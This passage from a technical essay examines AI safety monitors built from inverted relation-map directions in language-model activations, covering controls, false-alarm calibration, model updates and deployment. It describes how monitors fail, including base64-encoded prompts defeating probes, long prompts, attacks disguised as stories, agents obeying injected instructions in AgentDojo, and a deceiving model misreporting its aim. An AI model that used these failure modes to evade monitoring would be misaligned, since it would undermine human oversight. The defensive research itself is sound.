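The inversion procedure returns a unit vector for any input, even one that represents no concept. One control is to shuffle the country labels among the object activations, so that the direction labeled "France" averages objects from several countries. Another is to invert a random vector drawn from a distribution with the same mean and covariance as real object activations. Repeating either control a few dozen times, with everything else unchanged, shows what results to expect when there is no concept.

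If the real direction for France separates French cities from other cities no better than the shuffled directions do, it contains no useful information about France. If a shuffled direction separates French cities from ordinary text almost as well as the real one does, both mostly detect cities. The second outcome is quite likely because all the directions share a component. The accuracy measure that Chanin and colleagues used would not detect this outcome.

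Valer and colleagues ran this kind of control on their probes by shuffling the activations among the sentences and training the same kind of probe on the mismatched pairs. For truthfulness on Llama, this lowered the F1 score from 0.94 to 0.49, so the original probe had found a real connection. For subjectivity on Gemma, the real and shuffled probes both scored 0.50 because Gemma gave almost the same answer probabilities for every sentence, leaving too little variation for a probe to learn from.

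Without such a control, a map that always gives the same answer can appear to work. In the same study, the Jacobian-based map for subjectivity on Llama matched the model's answers well but the correct labels very poorly. The model was strongly biased towards answering "False" under the prompt used for the map. Lu and colleagues guarded against this by comparing faithfulness with the score from always predicting the model's most common answer for that relation. Averaged over relations, their maps scored 0.53 to 0.56 on the four models, compared with 0.20 for the constant answer.

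### Compare with a difference of means

The difference of means between French and other cities also gives a direction, without any inversion. Computing it on the same halves of the data shows how much two refits differ merely because they use different cities. If refits of the inverted direction are 50 degrees apart and refits of the difference of means are 20 degrees apart, the map and its inverse probably account for the extra instability. The inverted direction might still be worth using if it detects French cities better, but the team should know that it is less stable.

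The comparison must use the same examples for both methods. The inverted direction uses cities in other countries to estimate the map, so the difference of means should use those cities as negatives. Chanin and colleagues compared their directions with plain averages, without subtracting the other cities, which may be part of why the averages did worse.

Another useful check is to project the difference of means onto the input directions that the rank-k inverse keeps, then compare the result with the inverted direction. If the relation map were exact, inversion would return only a projected average of subject activations, as an earlier section showed. If the two directions nearly coincide after the shared part is removed from both, the object activations contribute little, and a team could use the projection without the inverse. If they differ and the inverted direction works better on new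 examples, the object activations are contributing something useful.

### Predicting which relations have usable maps

These tests take some work, so it would help to know first which relations are worth testing. Existing predictors estimate faithfulness or causality rather than the stability of the inverse, so they are better for ruling out relations than for approving them.

Rohweder and colleagues found a way to predict faithfulness without using the relation. Their entity lens, the method behind the experiment with French speakers, uses a neutral prompt made of a subject followed by "is known for". It averages the Jacobians for eight subjects of the same type, such as countries, and applies the average to the difference between a new subject's activation and those of the eight. The result ranks the words that the model associates with the new subject. The researchers then check where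 the model's answer to the relation appears in the ranking. Its typical rank was about 7 for capitals and about 30,000 for companies' chief executives.

Across 28 relations on OLMo-3-7B, the lens's score had a Spearman rank correlation of 0.74 with faithfulness. Removing any one type of subject left the correlation between 0.70 and 0.80. Rohweder and colleagues conclude that a relation tends to have a faithful map when the subject already evokes the answer, regardless of how the prompt is worded. Maps for a name's gender were more faithful than the lens's score predicted, because there are only two possible answers. Maps for people's parents were less faithful than predicted, because nearly every person has a different answer.

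The correlation was lower than 0.74 on six other models, ranging from 0.43 to 0.69. On three of these, decoding the subject's activation directly into words, with no Jacobian, predicted faithfulness at least as well. The correlation also depends on the exact prompt. On Qwen3 8B Base, eight versions of the neutral prompt gave correlations between 0.24 and 0.73, and adding a line break before the original prompt raised the correlation from 0.34 to 0.66. The lens is poor at predicting which individual facts a map will get right, with a median correlation of 0.24 within relations. The lens also requires a named entity as the subject, so it would not apply directly to a relation about deceptive statements.

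Another predictor is how often a relation's subjects and objects appear together in the training data. Merullo and colleagues counted this for 24 factual relations in the data used to train OLMo models. A relation's average count correlated with its causality score at 0.82, including at early stages of training. Average causality exceeded 0.9 for relations whose pairs appeared together at least about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for the smaller OLMo-1B. Stars and their constellations appeared together only about 21 times on average. Given five examples, OLMo-7B named the constellation correctly 84 percent of the time, but causality was only 0.44, so a model can evidently recall facts accurately without having a good relation map for them.

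These are correlations, and Merullo and colleagues did not retrain a model on different data to test whether frequency is the cause. The relationship was also weaker in other tests. On OLMo-3-7B, Rohweder and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.46 between joint frequency and faithfulness, and a stronger one, 0.57, for the frequency of the object alone. For eight commonsense relations, Merullo and colleagues found a correlation of 0.42 with causality. They suggest that counting words works badly for these relations because a text can describe what a historian does without using the word "historian". Deception has the same problem, since most lies in the training data appear without the word "lie".

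A result for one model may not hold for another, whatever the predictor. When Valer and colleagues trained probes to predict the models' answers about which language a sentence was in, the F1 score was 0.98 on Llama and 0.62 on Gemma. *The Geometric Canary* (2026) proposes a measure of how stable a model's representations are, which might help to compare models or detect when an update has changed one. The measure could not replace tests on the inverted direction, because the relation map between activations can be ill-conditioned even when the activations are perfectly stable.

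## What an unstable direction does to a safety monitor

A safety monitor is useful if it catches dangerous cases without raising more false alarms than people can investigate. Dangerous cases are rare, so the false-alarm rate has to be very low. At such rates, a modest error in the direction can make a monitor miss half the cases it would otherwise catch, while hardly changing its AUC.

### From an angle to missed cases

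Suppose that harmless and dangerous activations each follow a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation 1 in every direction, and that their averages are 4 units apart. The best reading direction then points from one average to the other, and the average scores along it are 4 standard deviations apart. If the direction is off by 39 degrees, as the plain inverse was in the earlier two-dimensional example, the gap shrinks by a factor of cos 39° = 0.78. The average scores are then only 4 × 0.78 = 3.12 apart, while the scores within each group still have a standard deviation of 1.

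The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows the effect at every threshold. It plots the share of dangerous cases caught against the share of harmless cases flagged. The area under this curve is the AUC, which is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for guessing. If d is the separation and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, then

AUC = Φ(d/√2)

share caught = Φ(d − z),

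where z is the threshold's distance above the average harmless score. For one false alarm in 10,000, z is 3.72.

| Angular error | AUC | Caught at 1% false alarms | Caught at 0.1% | Caught at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.998 | 95% | 82% | 61% |
| 20° | 0.996 | 92% | 75% | 52% |
| 39° | 0.986 | 79% | 51% | 27% |
| 60° | 0.921 | 37% | 14% | 4% |

A 39-degree error in the direction lowers the AUC by only 0.012, but the monitor loses more than half of its detections at the strictest threshold. The AUC changes so little because it averages over all false-alarm rates, most of which are too high to be acceptable.

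Suppose a model handles a million conversations a day, 100 of them dangerous. If the monitor's threshold is set to flag one in 10,000 harmless conversations, it raises about 100 false alarms a day with either direction. It catches 61 of the dangerous conversations with the correct direction but 27 with the turned one, so the share of alarms that are real falls from 38 to about 21 percent. Lowering the threshold until the monitor also caught 61 with the turned direction would produce about 2,300 false alarms a day. If only one conversation in a million were dangerous, even the correct direction would produce about 160 false alarms for each dangerous conversation caught.

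### When activations vary more in some directions

The turned direction consists of a correct part and an erroneous part at right angles to it. If activations have standard deviation σ along the erroneous part, and still 1 along the correct part, the separation becomes

d = 4 cos θ / √(cos²θ + σ² sin²θ).

With θ = 39 degrees and σ = 3, the separation falls to 1.5 and the monitor catches only 1.4 percent of dangerous cases at a false alarm rate of one in 10,000. With σ = 0.1, the error has almost no effect, because the erroneous part of the direction adds nearly the same amount to every score and adjusting the threshold can correct for it.

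Magnified error in an inverted direction lies mostly along the input directions that the relation map shrinks most. Activations may vary a lot or a little along those directions, so an error of the same angle could be disastrous or harmless. A team can tell which by measuring how much ordinary activations vary along the difference between two refits of the direction.

The error was mostly harmless in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026). Tsatsos trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, a chat model and a distilled model (one trained on the reasoning of a stronger model). The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had turned by 17 to 35 degrees. For the distilled models, the cosine rule predicts that a probe keeps 82 to 86 percent of the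 separation between the classes, but the probes kept 88 to 98 percent. Their AUC changed by at most 0.011.

This result is encouraging for trained probes, but it doesn't rule out a large loss at a strict threshold, because a change of 0.011 in AUC is about what the table gives for an error of 39 degrees. An inverted direction may also lose more than the cosine rule predicts, because it hasn't been trained, as a probe has, to give little weight to noisy directions.

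### How much data a threshold needs

Neither Chanin and colleagues nor *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, which extends their method, tested an inverted direction as a safety monitor. The monitoring studies discussed here all used detectors trained on labels, but many of their findings concern what happens after a monitor has computed a score, and these apply to any direction.

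A long task gives a monitor many chances to raise a false alarm. If a threshold flags 5 percent of harmless steps, and the steps are independent, it raises a false alarm in about 40 percent of harmless ten-step tasks. Gao (2026) therefore argues in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that the false-alarm rate should be measured per item that someone has to review, such as a whole task. With a stricter threshold, the same problem returns in longer tasks. At one false alarm per 10,000 steps, an agent that takes 1,000 independent steps per task still triggers an alarm in nearly 10 percent of harmless tasks.

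Gao also measured how well monitors with a high AUC work once their thresholds are fixed. One monitor used activations and the words of the prompt to detect high-stakes requests. Its AUC was 0.957, but with a threshold meant to allow a 5 percent false-alarm rate, it caught only 64 percent of the high-stakes requests. A similar monitor, which predicted whether Llama-3.2-3B would refuse a request, had an AUC of 0.935 and caught 72 percent of refusals. Both monitors missed some of these cases because Gao set the thresholds cautiously, so that the true false-alarm rate would be below 5 percent with 95 percent confidence. The actual rates were 0.7 and 2.4 percent.

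Showing that a monitor rarely raises false alarms takes a lot of harmless data. If a threshold flags a fraction α of harmless tasks, the chance that it flags none of m independent ones is (1 − α)^m. Setting the threshold at the highest score among m harmless tasks therefore gives 95 percent confidence that the false-alarm rate is at most α only if (1 − α)^m is at most 0.05. This takes 59 tasks for α = 5 percent, 299 for 1 percent and almost 30,000 for one in 10,000. One of Gao's experiments had only 23 harmless tasks for calibration, so the monitor abstained, and Gao did not count the resulting lack of alarms as a false-alarm rate of zero.

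This requirement is no harder to meet for inverted directions than for probes, since a team has plenty of harmless tasks. Measuring the detection rate is harder. A team with three known dangerous cases could easily overestimate it, because a monitor that catches 27 percent of such cases has a 62 percent chance of catching at least one of the three.

### Text that differs from the calibration data

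A threshold becomes less reliable as the text the monitor scores differs more from the text used to set it. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect cyberattack requests in short prompts, then tested them on prompts of up to about a million tokens. A linear probe that averaged its scores over all tokens missed 14 percent of short attacks and 99 percent of long ones. Averaging is a likely cause, because a 1,000-token request makes up about a thousandth of a million-token prompt.

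Taking the highest score instead can cause many false alarms. One probe that did this missed none of the long attacks but flagged 82 percent of ordinary long prompts. Kramár and colleagues selected a design that computes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest. It missed 3 percent of the long attacks and flagged 1.2 percent of the ordinary long prompts, but it missed 42 percent of attacks that another model had disguised as stories.

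An inverted direction needs the same kind of rule for combining scores. It is also estimated only at the last token of a known subject. In a long conversation the subject isn't marked, so the monitor has to apply the direction at tokens where it wasn't estimated.

Angular error can also create false alarms on unfamiliar text. In the example with equal noise, suppose that computer code differs from the calibration text only in that its average activation is shifted 3 units along the erroneous part of the turned direction. The correct direction still flags harmless code at the intended rate of 0.01 percent, but the turned direction flags 3.3 percent of it.

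Gao found a smaller mismatch in AgentDojo, a set of tests in which an agent reads a document containing a hidden instruction and may carry it out. The monitor read the agent's activations just after the document and predicted whether the agent would obey the instruction. Thresholds meant to allow 10 percent false alarms produced 19 to 20 percent on new tasks, a gap that would be very unlikely if those tasks resembled the calibration tasks. At a threshold meant to allow 5 percent false alarms, a version of the monitor with an AUC of 0.92 caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed at least once in ten attempts. The AUC compares single attempts and the detection rate counts cases, so they measure slightly different things, but the detection rate is what an operator would experience.

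Changing the inputs can also damage the ranking. In *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026), rewording prompts without changing their meaning hurt decisions at a fixed threshold more than it hurt the AUC. But when the researchers encoded both harmful and harmless prompts in base64, a way of writing data as a string of letters and digits, the scores no longer separated the harmful prompts from the harmless ones, so choosing a new threshold could not fix the problem.

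### When the developer updates the model

Fine-tuning a model changes its activations, so an old direction may no longer fit them. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* measured this for four kinds of probe on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, in 2,520 combinations of probe, layer and update. Quantization, which stores weights with fewer bits, lowered the AUC by 0.05 or more in 1 to 3 percent of cases, while fine-tuning did so in 43 to 54 percent. Over all updates, the median AUC of probes for harmful requests fell by 0.024, but their median detection rate at a 1 percent false alarm rate fell by ten percentage points. Newly trained probes recovered 98 percent of the lost AUC in the median case, so the information was usually still present but in a different direction.

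Inverted directions are presumably vulnerable to the same kind of rotation, which would add to any error they already have. As with refits, the two errors are nearly perpendicular if they are independent, so their cosines multiply. This is a derivation, not a published result. If an update turns the correct direction by 30 degrees, a direction that was already 39 degrees off has a cosine of 0.78 × 0.87 = 0.68 with the new correct direction. In the equal-noise example, detection at one false alarm in 10,000 falls from 27 to 15 percent. Estimating the direction again would remove only the error caused by the update.

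A monitor's threshold may fail after a model update even if its direction still works. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained probes for harmful prompts, set thresholds to flag 1 percent of harmless ones, and applied both unchanged after 16 public model updates. They repeated two updates on a second dataset, for 18 tests in total. In the first nine tests, which mostly compared a base model with its instruction-following version, the false-alarm rate at least doubled eight times. In the other nine, which mostly involved models that already followed instructions, it at least doubled twice and fell sharply once. The two groups also differed in prompt format, so the type of update may not explain the difference.

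The most extreme results came from versions of Mistral-7B. Going from the base model to the instruction-following one raised the false-alarm rate from 1.0 to 15.1 percent, although the AUC fell by less than 0.006. A later update made false alarms rarer but cut the share of harmful prompts caught from 74 to 37 percent. The AUC again barely changed, so a team that checked only the AUC would have approved both updates.

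Changes in the average and spread of the harmless scores explain these failures. In 57 of 63 further comparisons, they accounted for the new false-alarm rate to within a factor of 1.5. A shift in activations can affect the scores even when it is almost perpendicular to the probe. When Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B for 25 steps on a safety dataset, the average harmless activation moved at a cosine of only 0.04 to the probe direction, but it moved so far that this small component raised the scores. At the worst layer, the false-alarm rate was 21 times its target. If an inverted direction contains a large error, such shifts can also affect the score through that error.

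Resetting the threshold on 1,000 stored harmless prompts brought false alarms back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times the target in all nine tests of the first group. This takes one pass through the new model and no new labels. But a new threshold can't restore a signal weakened by angular error. In simulations, *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (Varshney, 2026) found that a new threshold recovered 91 percent of the accuracy lost when all scores shifted by the same amount, but only 17 to 37 percent when the signal weakened.

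A team can also repair the activations. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* ran the same unlabelled text through the old and new models and fitted a linear map from the new activations back to the old ones. In all 111 cases that needed repair, the map met the study's standard, which was mostly to recover at least half of the lost AUC. A team could use such a map with any fixed direction. But Shire and Kim found that one version of the map left the false-alarm rate off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in every test, so the team would still have to reset the threshold.

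In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) describe each activation by its angles to the activations of several hundred fixed examples, called anchors, instead of by the model's own coordinates. They then train the probe on those angles. Because every model can process the same anchors, the probe can move from one model to another without new labels. On average, the transferred probes kept at least 85 percent of the AUC above chance, and they held up better than standard probes after fine-tuning. But a transferred probe for predicting whether a model would solve a mathematics problem had an AUC of only 0.52 on GPT-OSS-20B, compared with 0.79 for a newly trained probe.

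Anchors don't directly help an inverted direction, because its score is a dot product in one layer of one model. But a team can reuse its list of relation prompts on a new model. "Paris is located in the country of" has the same correct answer whichever model is used, so the team can estimate the map again without new labels. The team can also run an old dangerous transcript through the new model, but the activations will reflect how the new model represents the old model's behaviour, which may differ from how it represents its own.

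### Rounding differences

The same prompt can give slightly different activations depending on which other prompts the hardware processes with it and how many bits it uses per number. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, trained 768 probes for sentiment and spam on three models and tested them under different settings. Only 0.076 percent of verdicts on identical prompts changed. The rate rose to 12.9 percent where rounding differences had caused the model to generate different text, but this is little evidence against the probes because they were then judging different inputs.

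Scoring with an inverted direction should be about as stable, because the monitor only takes a dot product once the direction is fixed. Estimating the direction can be less stable. In the 16-bit format bfloat16, changing only the number of prompts processed together altered activations by about 1 percent in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. In the worked example, an output error of about that size, mainly in the weak direction, turned the recovered vector by 39 degrees. With 32-bit numbers, nearly all prompt activations in these two models stayed identical when the number of prompts changed. A team should therefore estimate the map and the object activations in 32 bits, even if it later runs the monitor in 16.

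### Does deception have a subject, a relation and an object?

Harmful intent fits the subject-relation-object form fairly well. The subject could be a user's request, the relation "asks for help with", and the object an activity such as cooking, tax returns, fraud or malware. The activation at the end of the request would have to represent the activity, which is plausible for a short request but less so for a plan spread over several messages. A relation with many objects also suits rare dangers better than one with only "harmful" and "harmless", because without dangerous examples the latter would have just one object left.

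Deception is harder to capture with a relation map than truthfulness, for which Valer and colleagues found good maps. Truthfulness depends only on the statement. To deceive someone is, roughly, to try to make them believe something you believe is false, so deception also depends on what the speaker believes and wants, and a model may represent these at different tokens. Honest mistakes are false but not deceptive, and a speaker can deceive by selecting true facts misleadingly. It might work better to map an utterance to the speaker's aim, with objects such as informing, joking, persuading and deceiving. One could estimate the map on the first three aims, then apply its inverse to the object activation for "deceiving".

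Someone would still have to label the examples. Most studies of relation maps use annotated subject-object pairs, as Valer and colleagues note. For cities, the pairs come from an atlas. For aims, people could annotate dialogue, or a language model could write stories in which the aim is known from the start. Using the monitored model's own answers would take less work, but it fails in the most important case, because a model that is deceiving its user may describe its aim as informing. The object activation would then represent the wrong aim. The activation for "deceiving" would therefore have to come from text about somebody else, and the inverted direction might detect stories about liars instead of a model that is lying.

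### Inverted directions, class means and trained probes

The best argument for inverted directions is that most of the data can be harmless. This matters most when the dangerous class is hard to distinguish, as a calculation for the difference of means shows. Let ρ be the distance between the class averages, in units of the typical standard deviation of one coordinate, and let D be the number of dimensions. With n dangerous examples and plenty of harmless ones, the cosine between the estimated and true differences is about

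ρ / √(ρ² + D/n).

This follows from Varshney's reasoning about the agreement between two estimates. With ρ = 4 and D = 4,096, as in the equal-noise example, three dangerous examples give a direction that is 84 degrees off, which is almost useless. It would take about 400 to reduce the error to 39 degrees, a cosine of 0.78. Suppose a relation map estimated on harmless cases reveals 192 input directions that contain the whole concept. Keeping only these directions reduces D to 192, and three dangerous examples then give an error of 63 degrees. That is still poor, but the improvement comes from harmless data alone.

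Measured separations are much larger, however. Varshney found ρ between 33 and 61 when comparing blatantly harmful requests with ordinary instructions in Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has 1,536 dimensions. By the same formula, three harmful examples would give a direction only 20 to 35 degrees off, leaving much less for an inverse to improve. These requests differ from ordinary instructions in vocabulary and style as well as intent, so subtle deception would probably have a smaller ρ. A team can estimate ρ before deciding whether a relation map is worth the effort.

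Results from artificial examples also support using class means. In *From Stories to Features*, a language model wrote 2,000 stories for each pair of opposing concepts, many of them relevant to deception or misaligned behaviour, for about 48 cents per pair. With eight stories on each side, the median AUC on new stories was between 0.81 and 0.93, depending on the model, but the cosine between two independently estimated directions was only 0.39 to 0.47. With 128 stories, the AUC was at least 0.985 and the cosine at least 0.91. So a few stories were enough to rank examples fairly well, but many more were needed for a stable direction, which matters more at a strict threshold. Searching with the directions also turned up examples of every concept in real conversations or web text, though fewer for unusual safety-related behaviours.

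Trained probes can correct for correlated noise and learn from difficult harmless examples. Kramár and colleagues, for instance, trained theirs on legitimate cybersecurity questions that resemble attacks. But probes can also learn superficial cues. Tsatsos's probes flagged 29 to 42 percent of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. A relation map estimated on neutral subjects may partly avoid this problem, because it comes from derivatives of the model's computation on text without alarming words. However, the object activation from a dangerous example can reintroduce the same cues.

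For most safety concepts, a team should start with a difference of means and use a trained probe once it has enough varied labels. An inverted direction is worth adding when dangerous examples are scarce, artificial ones are unconvincing, and there is a natural relation with many harmless objects. The team should keep it only if it catches more cases than the difference of means at the same false-alarm rate.

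### Deploying an inverted direction

An unstable direction is more useful for selecting conversations to check further than as the sole basis for stopping a model. In the example with a million conversations, the direction that was 39 degrees off could still catch 61 of the 100 dangerous ones if a second check filtered out 2,300 false alarms. A language model doing that check would read only about one conversation in 400. Kramár and colleagues used this arrangement to detect cyberattacks. They sent the 8 percent of prompts with the least certain probe scores to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the combination had a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone, though the error bars were wide. The second check may be weaker for deception, because a good lie can look honest in the text.

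Combining different kinds of evidence can also help. At a threshold meant to allow 5 percent false alarms, Gao's monitor caught 38 percent of high-stakes requests using the prompt's words, 50 percent using activations and 64 percent using both. Adding activations did not help on AgentDojo, though, so a team would need to test the combination on its own task.

Refits can improve the direction as well as reveal its instability. If the errors in m refits are independent and each refit has cosine c with the correct direction, their average has cosine

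c / √(c² + (1 − c²)/m).

With c = 0.78, averaging four refits reduces the angle from 39 to 22 degrees. In the equal-noise example, it raises detection from 27 to 50 percent at a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000. These figures are also derived. The refits need separate prompts, and averaging can't remove an error they share, such as one from using the same three dangerous examples. After averaging, the team can still use disagreement between the individual refits to decide which conversations need a closer look.

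After any fine-tuning, the team should take the monitor out of service until it has done the following:

1. Estimate the map, the constant and the object activations again on the new model, using the stored prompts.
2. Repeat the refit tests, and compare the direction with those from shuffled labels.
3. Set a new threshold on harmless tasks that resemble current use, with separate checks for long prompts, code and other common types of text.
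4. Run the known dangerous cases through the monitor, without having used them to choose the rank or threshold.

A spot check seems to be enough after quantization, but it should include the false-alarm rate, because the monitor's threshold can stop working even when AUC barely changes.

The monitor should abstain if the refits differ too much, if the real direction does no better than the shuffled ones, or if there are too few harmless tasks to support the threshold. It should also abstain on types of text that the calibration did not cover. The system must log an abstention as a missing check so that another monitor or a person can take over. If it logs "no alarm" instead, operators will wrongly believe that they have a safeguard.
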